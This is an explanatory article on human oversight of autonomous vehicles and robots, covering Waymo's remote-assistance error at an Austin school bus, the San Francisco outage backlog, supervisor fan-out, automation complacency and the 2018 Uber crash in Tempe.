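The traffic may also have misled the agent. Four drivers had passed the bus as if it were inactive before the agent answered. But passing cars are poor evidence that a bus is inactive, because human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year around school buses, according to what Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News.

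### How a reply can remove a correct caution

The Waymo car in Austin had already stopped when it requested remote assistance, so the agent's answer could only end the stop or leave it in place. Ending a needless stop saves time, but this stop was right, and the best the agent could do was keep the car stopped. In this situation a person can only make the car less cautious, although asking a person is often described as an extra layer of safety.

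How much should a "No" count, then? Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%. Suppose also that agents wrongly answer "No" for 5% of active buses and correctly answer "No" for 95% of inactive ones. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

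The agent is right far more often than not, but after a "No" there would still be about a one-in-three chance that the bus is active. If the car's initial estimate had been 50%, that chance would be 5%.

Whether 5% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake is. If the designers consider passing an active bus 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is active is below about 0.1%. If that chance starts at 90%, agents would have to miss fewer than one active bus in about 9,500 for their "No" to justify going. People answering quick questions about video all day probably can't do that. Waymo hasn't disclosed how its software weighs an answer, so these numbers can't show what happened inside the car in Austin. They do show that a system can treat the answer as one piece of evidence among several and stay stopped despite a "No".

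The car itself was the most obvious second source that could have contradicted the agent. If its software can recognise an extended stop arm, a simple rule could keep the car stationary while one is in view, whatever the agent answers. A second agent would help less than it seems, because both agents would be watching the same video and whatever misled one could easily mislead the other. Two agents who each miss 5% of active buses would both miss 0.25% only if their errors were independent.

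The bus's cameras record drivers who pass its stop arms, and investigators can use that footage later, but the car needed a warning at the time. HAAS Alert's system could supply one. School Bus Fleet noted in October 2026 that the system lets school buses with a transponder send warnings to approaching drivers. If driverless cars received such a signal, it would not depend on anyone interpreting a picture.

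The car could also have settled the matter by waiting. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that a robotaxi, whatever its reason to move, can wait until the bus has closed its door and turned off its indicators. This rule would cause some delay at active stops, and it needs an exception for a bus that has parked for the day. In that case, the car could proceed if an agent answered "No" and its own cameras had also detected no lights or stop arms for some time.

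The Austin school district proposed that Waymo keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. It maintains that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do.

### What seven companies told a senator

Markey had sent his questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026, a month before the NTSB published its account. The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave his office. Delays are one-way and in milliseconds.

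| Company | Can staff drive the car remotely? | Where staff work | Driver's licence | Network delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | US | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
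| Waymo | No, apart from an unused tool for creeping off a fast road | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | Median 150 or 250 |
| Zoox | No | United States | Required | At worst 333 |

Tesla is the only company of the seven that lets staff steer a car in ordinary service, though it says this is rare. The software must verify the connection and the car's condition before staff can steer.

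Waymo is the only one of these companies that uses staff abroad. Markey's office objects that a Philippine licence doesn't show knowledge of American road rules, and Waymo answers that it trains these agents on local rules. Any licence is a rough measure, because passing a driving test doesn't show that someone can read a bus's signals on a screen. The agent who misread them in Austin worked in Michigan. Working conditions also differ between companies. Interiano describes 12-hour shifts at Aurora, while May Mobility limits shifts to under eight hours and requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

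None of the letters gives a maximum delay in milliseconds beyond which staff must stop giving advice. Waymo instructs its agents to escalate if "significant latency" occurs, and its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. Nuro and Motional also rely on the car to reach a safe state if it loses contact. Markey's office found no federal standard for delay in remote assistance and no research that identifies a dangerous level. It wants federal safety benchmarks for remote assistance as a whole.

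All seven companies withheld the frequency of requests. Waymo argued that the raw number is not material, because its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. This is a fair objection to counting every request, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would exclude requests the cars resolved alone. May Mobility warned that comparisons could mislead because companies measure these things differently. Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but the total number of interactions could have risen over the same period.

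Markey also asked about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional replied that there had been none. Waymo treated the question as confidential in its letter of 17 February, which came five weeks after the Austin event and two weeks before the NTSB made the event public.

Regulators can demand more information than a senator can request by letter, but the public may not see the answers. In a separate inquiry about school zones, NHTSA asked when each car involved in an incident had requested assistance, where the assistance came from and how long any delay lasted. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but not the answers. For cars with nobody on board, NHTSA didn't separately ask for the wording of the request or the agent's reply, the details that mattered most in Austin.

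### Who is in charge

Waymo says its driving system is always in charge of the driving task and treats a remote agent's advice as just one more input. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, spent several days at one of Waymo's remote-assistance sites, examining training, daily practice and whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide. This supports Waymo's description of the work as remote assistance, but Waymo reports no error rate from the audit. The guide comes from an industry consortium, and Aurora says it led the writing of the guide's definitions.

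Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the distinction behind this position. He wrote after a Senate hearing in February 2026 at which Waymo defended its use of remote staff. Being in charge of a task, he argues, doesn't mean performing all of it. An agent who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving, and Koopman says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Calling the advice one additional input doesn't change this, in his view, because the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer that determines the force at the wheels, and the person pressing it is still a driver.

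Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it requests remote assistance. This is the least convincing part of his case because a remote Waymo agent, unlike a Level 2 driver, can't brake the car and has no duty to watch for a child stepping into the street. Labeling the car Level 2 would therefore imply a safeguard that doesn't exist.

Stopping for a school bus protects children whom a driver can't see yet, and the agent's "No" removed that protection. Waymo is right that the car keeps control of the steering and brakes, and if a child had stepped out on East Oltorf Street, it might well have stopped in time. But Shepardson reported that in Santa Monica, by Waymo's own account, its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and still hit a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and a school bus hides children at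 least as well as an SUV does.

Koopman's main conclusion is that regulators should ask whether the car and its assistant together are acceptably safe, whether or not anyone calls the agent a driver. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars ask agents about 1,000 school buses with active signals. Agents wrongly answer "No" for 20 of them, and the cars reject five of those answers and illegally pass the other 15 buses. A test of the driving software that always supplied correct answers would record no violations, and a test of the agents alone would record 20 errors, so neither test would count the 15 illegal passes.

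## How many robots one person can oversee

Remote assistance works only if someone is free when a robot needs help. One person can serve many robots if each rarely needs it. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can oversee at an acceptable level of performance.

### Neglect time and interaction time

The simplest estimate of fan-out uses two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before it needs a person, and interaction time is how long the person then takes to help it. Suppose a delivery robot runs for ten minutes on its own and then needs two minutes of help. While it runs, the person can help five other robots for two minutes each, and then return to the first just as it needs help again. That makes six robots:

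fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 10/2 + 1 = 6

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure using activity time instead of neglect time. If activity time covers the robot's whole cycle, including the time a person spends helping it, dividing it by interaction time gives the same answer (12/2 = 6).

The ratio can be very large. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives both times for a single robot practising four tasks. The robot ran for 1,365 seconds with 42 seconds of help in the test-tube task, and for 2,472 seconds with 21 seconds of help in the disk task. Under the formula, these times give fan-outs of about 33 and 118. The paper itself claims much less, estimating that one person shared by ten such robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting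 times.

Interaction time depends heavily on how autonomous the robot is. *Teleoperation system for multiple robots with intuitive hand recognition interface* describes a test in which 11 people each sent three mobile robots to three destinations. One participant was busy for 9% of the run when the robots navigated automatically and 94% when he steered them himself.

The formula assumes that each robot needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. In the example, a person overseeing six robots has no spare time, so if two robots stop at once, one has to wait and the delay passes on to the rest.

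Switching robots also takes time, because the person has to work out where the next robot is and what it was doing. If that takes half a minute, the interaction time in the example rises to 2.5 minutes and fan-out falls to five. Software can speed up the switch, but it can also make people lose track of the wider mission. Pilots complained of this when an early version of FleetScape automatically centred the view on whichever drone they selected and followed it. Xu and colleagues replaced this behaviour with a gentler zoom.

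Mistakes don't enter the formula either. A hasty wrong answer shortens interaction time and so raises fan-out.

### Experiments with several robots

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested how many driverless cars one person can help at once. Its 23 participants guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Between one and four cars requested help at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. Participants drew a path with the mouse, placed a series of points, or chose from paths the system offered. Each person tried all 12 combinations of input method and number of cars, 30 requests in total, and rated the workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

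People could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse. The software could produce seven simultaneous requests, but the researchers stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four were highly demanding. Participants resolved the fewest requests when they drew paths by hand. At the initial zoom level, drawing a path took at least ten inputs per car, compared with three for choosing an offered path, the method participants preferred. The simulation left out network delay, and the participants weren't trained remote operators, so the limit in a real control room could be higher or lower than four.

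Xu and colleagues had six professional pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones that mostly flew themselves while inspecting a building site. The pilots wore headsets showing a miniature 3D model of the site. In tests, they stayed aware of the mission and of safety problems with five to ten drones. With more, their workload rose, and they stopped following the whole fleet and reacted to alerts instead. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, but the change in behaviour matters more than the exact number. A pilot who only reacts to alerts depends on the drone to detect problems, much as a Waymo agent depends on the car to request help.

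*GURU* (2026) reports that field studies in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), by Oregon State University and the delivery-drone company Wing, found no such effect. It tested pilots during normal operations, encounters with crewed aircraft and bad weather, and concluded that its results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Wing has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the partners left the factors they expected to harm performance for a second phase. The result is still plausible, because an extra drone that needs nothing adds almost no work, whereas every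 extra car in the roadworks experiment came with a request. The rate of requests is probably a better guide to workload than the number of robots.

Dividing the work can also help. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots. One walks the floor, resets the robots and uses a portable keyboard to flag those in trouble. The other wears a virtual-reality headset and takes control of the flagged robots. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) measured how well operators handled different kinds of failure and assigned new failures accordingly. The operators had to pause another task each time a robot failed. Matching failures to operators shortened the total time to finish the work and spread the load more evenly.

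### A queue with invented numbers

Suppose a robotaxi company has 2,000 cars on the road and 70 agents on duty. Each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The number of agents busy at any moment is, on average,

2,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 17

If the cars request help independently, the number of busy agents will vary around 17 but almost never reach 70, so hardly any car waits. One agent could serve 120 cars according to the fan-out formula, so the company looks heavily overstaffed.

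Now suppose the power fails in a city where 800 of the cars are driving. The traffic lights are dark at nearly every junction, so each car requests help again two minutes after its last answer. The scenes are also harder to interpret, so each answer takes one minute. Fan-out falls from 120 to three, and 70 agents can keep up with only 210 cars.

All 70 agents are now constantly busy and give 70 answers a minute, so answering every car once takes 800/70 ≈ 11.4 minutes. A car spends two of those minutes driving and one receiving its answer, so the average wait is about 8.4 minutes. At any moment, about 590 of the 800 cars are stopped in the queue.

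This queue can't grow without limit, because a car can't send another question while it waits. The example ignores the other 1,200 cars. If each kept sending one question an hour and agents answered their questions first, those cars would occupy ten agents, and the average wait in the city without power would rise to about 10.3 minutes.

### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes also asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go and waits for an answer.

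Three days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog. In some cases the delayed answers had added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

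According to Waymo's filing to the state's utilities regulator (2026), the first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

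*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six for the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline was in effect a second queue, and it filled up at the same time as the first. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

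It is unclear how much of this the volume of requests caused. The timing fits Waymo's explanation, since the cars coped with dark signals for hours and got into difficulty when requests surged. The company also had little reason to invent an explanation that makes its own staffing look inadequate. But lost connections are another possible cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the 5G mobile network failed and that cars lost contact with the company. Waymo didn't mention this in its answer to the regulator about causes. A car without a connection can't send a request, so the surge implies that many cars were still connected, but others may have been cut off.

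Waymo admits that the backlog was a cause of the blocked junctions, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 1,593 stops it explains. The company gave the regulator no count of requests and no waiting times, and it points out that the stops include ordinary ones, such as waiting behind another vehicle. Some public figures are also muddled. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a county agency's summary of a March 2026 hearing, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars.

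Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars requested human input and waited, roughly as their designers intended. Waiting for input is a sensible rule when only one car needs help.

### What a staffing ratio leaves out

Companies and journalists often express staffing as the number of cars per agent. The article *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, cites an industry newsletter's figures of 40 for the Chinese company WeRide in 2025, up from ten a year earlier, and 20 for its competitor Pony AI. The newsletter calculated a figure of 43 for Waymo by dividing the company's fleet size by the number of agents on duty. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had only three cars per agent.

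The magazine treats the ratio as a sign of how mature the technology is, which is reasonable on ordinary days, when cars that need less help can share an agent with more cars. But the ratio is an average, and averages are useful here only while cars need help for unrelated reasons. A construction site in Phoenix doesn't affect whether a car in Austin needs help. A power failure makes hundreds of cars need help at once, and they tend to need it with the same problem because they run the same software. In the invented example, the ratio stays the same all day while the wait rises from almost nothing to over eight minutes.

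*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches (2019)* calculates staffing for driverless taxis whose requests arrive in groups. In its most extreme setting, with batches of 500, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need at most 1,000 operators, and perhaps substantially fewer. This assures only that each operator could cover at least one car on average, which is much weaker than 43 cars per agent. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems (2024)* considers an emergency in which 147,000 vehicles request a remote driver at once, and puts the number of remote drivers available in the United States at 19,072.

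Peaks in demand are easier to manage when they are predictable. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations (2023)* simulated remotely driven trucks in the Dutch province of South Holland. With one driver for every two trucks, the average wait was under ten minutes and the trucks covered more than 95% of their required distance. Trips bunched at certain hours, but those hours are predictable, unlike the timing of a substation fire, so a company can schedule shifts around them.

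### Shortening the queue, or making it harmless

The invented power failure gives a rough idea of how much each remedy could achieve.

| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 minutes |
| 140 agents instead of 70 | 2.7 minutes |
| Answers take 30 seconds instead of a minute | 3.2 minutes |
| Each car asks again after 12 minutes instead of two | Close to zero |

Reducing the number of requests helps most, and it was Waymo's first remedy. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests at dark signals. As a result, agents check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether that matters depends on how often agents had told a car not to go when it was about to make a mistake, which Waymo hasn't published. If agents nearly always confirmed the car's plan, their checks mostly caused delay.

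Priority rules change which cars wait, but they don't shorten the average wait. They could still have helped the ambulance, because freeing a car that is blocking an emergency vehicle does more good than freeing one at the kerb. Waymo told the March hearing that it had set up a kind of triage, and it has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents can't just rank the cars one by one. They may need to move a particular car before they can help the one behind it.

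Safe stopping doesn't shorten the queue, but it makes the wait less harmful. A car that has pulled over can wait eight minutes without holding anybody up. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one. But pulling over takes space, which a large fleet can run out of. On 4 July 2026, according to KQED (2026), more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours.

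The remaining option is reserve staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Removing the wait in the invented example would take about 267 agents, nearly four times as many as were on duty. On an ordinary day only 17 would be busy at any moment, so the company would have to give the rest other work that they could drop when the queue began to grow.

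## Watching a robot that seldom fails, and taking over in time

The Waymo cars that queued for help in San Francisco had detected that they needed it, but a robot that confidently misreads a scene sends no request, so only a person who is already watching can catch the mistake. Level 2 drivers, safety operators behind the wheel of test cars, and surgeons overseeing an autonomous instrument all have this job. The job gets harder as the robot improves, because the person sees fewer mistakes and gets less practice at correcting them.

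### Why watching gets worse

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Much of the operator's remaining work is watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

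People are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. Later studies have found it in people who guard computer networks, run semi-automated trains and control industrial processes. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to monitor the machine, but then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log was a traditional way to keep them attentive, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

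Automation complacency is a separate problem in which people check a system less because it usually works, and it can happen even when they are wide awake. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Their 40 participants worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse than the others at catching the routine's failures.

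The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so the result may reflect how predictable the routine was as much as how good it was. The experiment also showed that complacency depends on what else a person has to do. When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or changing. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey similarly found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. This makes complacency look less like laziness, because if a gauge has been right for 20 minutes and the fuel needs attention now, it is sensible to look at the fuel until the gauge is wrong.

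People with only one task performed well, which may be compatible with Bainbridge's half-hour limit even though it seems to contradict it. Each session ended after 30 minutes, about when she would expect attention to fail. The researchers also needed enough failures to count within two hours, whereas a good test car might go for months without a dangerous one. And participants in a laboratory can't easily start a second task, as a bored operator in a car can.

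Later work, summarised in slides from NASA, suggests that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. As an invented example, suppose a test car makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its operator catches 90, so ten get through. An update then cuts the mistakes to ten a year. The operator now sees a mistake every five weeks instead of twice a week, and may catch only half of them, letting five through. That is still half as many as before, but a company that kept the old 90% in its safety calculations would expect only one, and would underestimate the remaining danger by a factor of five.

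### Planted failures and practice by hand

Bainbridge noted that people often suggest showing the watcher more failures as a remedy. She warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

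Her objection is weaker if the company fakes the failure on the watcher's screen instead of causing it in the robot. The company could occasionally show a person monitoring video feeds a recorded clip of a car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The software would have to keep the person's response from reaching a real car and return the live picture immediately. This is much harder to do for someone in the driver's seat, since nobody can safely let a car drive at a pedestrian to test the operator. Companies can use dummies on a closed course, but an operator there expects a test.

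Planted failures would also let a company measure a monitor's miss rate, which it otherwise couldn't do. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching 59 planted failures in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Catching all 59 would therefore be good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 20. At one test an hour and four hours a shift, 59 tests would take about 15 shifts. The calculation assumes that planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones and that the monitor can't tell when one is due. Even then, the tests measure how well people watch when failures come hourly, and people may watch less closely once the tests stop.

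The other remedy is to give the person some of the work back. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that returning control to the operator at intervals can prevent complacency. This also helps maintain skills, which Bainbridge considered as serious a problem as attention. An experienced plant operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. She argued that after months of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Takeovers usually come when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary work does.

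Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. A test driver could easily drive part of each route manually. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training, although a company would normally expect to save money there.

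### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's final report combines the car's data with video from a camera that faced the operator.

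| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle and predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
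| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed the classification, so it couldn't detect that the woman was walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's engineers added the one-second delay in braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time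 to act, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. If the maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, the system wouldn't brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. Uber had removed an automatic safeguard and was relying on the operator in its place.

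She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look, on the first lap of the route, lasted 26.5 seconds and was on the same stretch of road. At the 45 mph limit there, a car travels more than 500 metres in that time. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't.

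The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

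The investigators called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, but that evening's drive could not have made her complacent, because her phone was already streaming when she reached the public road. She had, however, completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, so she may have learned over several months that it rarely needed her. The vigilance decrement is a weaker explanation, because her 26.5-second look came only about 15 minutes after she entered public roads, well within Bainbridge's half hour.

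### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had a camera pointed at every operator, but no one regularly reviewed the recordings. The company said managers made spot checks, but these were infrequent and usually followed a report about someone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Since the checks mostly followed reports, that number is weak evidence of how many others were doing the same. No colleague had reported the operator in Tempe, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

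Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. The company then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, gave both jobs to one person and used the freed staff to run more cars. That person now had to monitor the car while doing a competing manual task, a combination that encourages complacency. The change also removed a colleague whose presence would make most people less likely to watch television at the wheel.

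When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back in the car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also stopped delaying the car's braking in emergencies. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber cut the maximum time at the wheel from ten hours to four and required a break after two. The NTSB said the second operator and the live monitoring "begin" to address the failures of supervision.

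A two-hour limit on shifts is a reasonable protection against tiredness, but it doesn't solve the problem of attention. Shorter shifts would probably have made no difference in Tempe, where the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Two hours is also four times as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch effectively.

The chime is more promising, mostly because it can make it hard to fall into the habit of looking away, long before an emergency. Suppose it had sounded whenever the operator looked down for three seconds. Her last look down began about six seconds before impact, so she would have heard the chime with three seconds left. By the NTSB's calculation, she had to brake fully by about two seconds before impact to stop in time. That leaves only about one second for her to look up, see the pedestrian and brake. But seven of her looks down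 in the last three minutes had lasted three seconds or more. The chime would have sounded during each of them and many times earlier in the trip, and a supervisor would have received the reports.

### From noticing to acting

A takeover has four stages. The person must notice that something is happening, understand that the robot won't deal with it, decide what to do and then do it. A single takeover time covers all four stages, so it may not show which one went wrong.

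The operator in the Tempe crash took over twice on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A car at 45 mph covers 60 metres in that time. The alert had told her what to do, so she had little to understand or decide. In the crash, she took the wheel about one second after looking up. This second takeover was about three times as fast but useless, because she steered left a fiftieth of a second before impact and didn't brake until afterwards. Takeover times therefore need to be paired with a measure of quality, such as how much the car had slowed or how far it had moved out of the way.

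An alert mainly helps the operator notice a problem, and only if it comes early enough. Uber's came 0.2 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulation, the car's standard collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, giving an operator about half a second to react before the two-second deadline for stopping. From 3.8 seconds before impact, Uber's system switched back and forth between classifying the pedestrian as "vehicle" and "other". An alert at that moment would have left nearly two seconds to start braking. But classifications may also flicker over harmless things, and an operator who hears too many false alarms will soon ignore them. Bainbridge similarly noted that too many flashing red lights in a control room confuse operators more than they help.

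Understanding is the easiest stage for designers to overlook because a camera can't record it. Victor and colleagues tested it in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) through three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act.

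Reminders to supervise the car kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object. They crashed despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. The researchers concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. In the researchers' view, being engaged means understanding the need to act, which looking at the road and holding the wheel don't guarantee.

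A test track may exaggerate the effect. Some drivers may have assumed that researchers wouldn't let them hit anything dangerous, and a garbage bag isn't worth swerving hard to avoid. With only 76 drivers, the true share could be from about 18% to 39%. But even 18% would be alarming for people who were looking at the object and had been told the system's limits.

The result matters for ordinary Level 2 cars, many of which have used steering-wheel sensors to check that the driver is paying attention. The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation behind two crashes of such cars, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and one in Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. Eye-tracking cameras are a clear improvement on steering-wheel sensors, and one would probably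 have caught the operator in Tempe, but it would not have flagged the 21 drivers on the test track.

Deciding when to brake is harder for a supervisor than for a driver, because the supervisor also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Suppose the car normally starts braking three seconds before it would reach a pedestrian, and a person must brake at least two seconds before to stop in time. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car responds has one second left to act. A more cautious supervisor could take over whenever a pedestrian appears, but then the company would never learn whether the car can handle pedestrians. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and not merely because the system had misclassified something, which pushes the decision towards the last moment.

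For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge saw no good role for a person. She wrote that the automatic response has to be reliable, whatever it costs, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Victor and colleagues similarly concluded that car designers should either make the automation independent of the driver or leave the driver in no doubt that they have to take part.

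### Overseeing a surgical robot

A surgeon who watches a learned surgical robot has some advantages over a safety driver. The instruments can often hold still while the surgeon thinks, which a car at 45 mph can't do. The operation also divides into named steps, which give the surgeon natural moments for a check. The surgeon is still under time pressure, because a torn artery keeps bleeding even if the robot has stopped.

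The best-known recent example is SRT-H, which Kim and colleagues presented in 2025. One learned model chooses the next step and describes it in words, and a second turns those words into instrument movements. The researchers tested it on part of a gallbladder removal, using eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot completed all eight without human intervention. This is impressive for a learned policy, but eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The test also can't show how well a surgeon would supervise the robot, because nobody had to take over. In a patient, the surgeon would have to notice a clip heading for the wrong duct and stop the robot before the clip closed.

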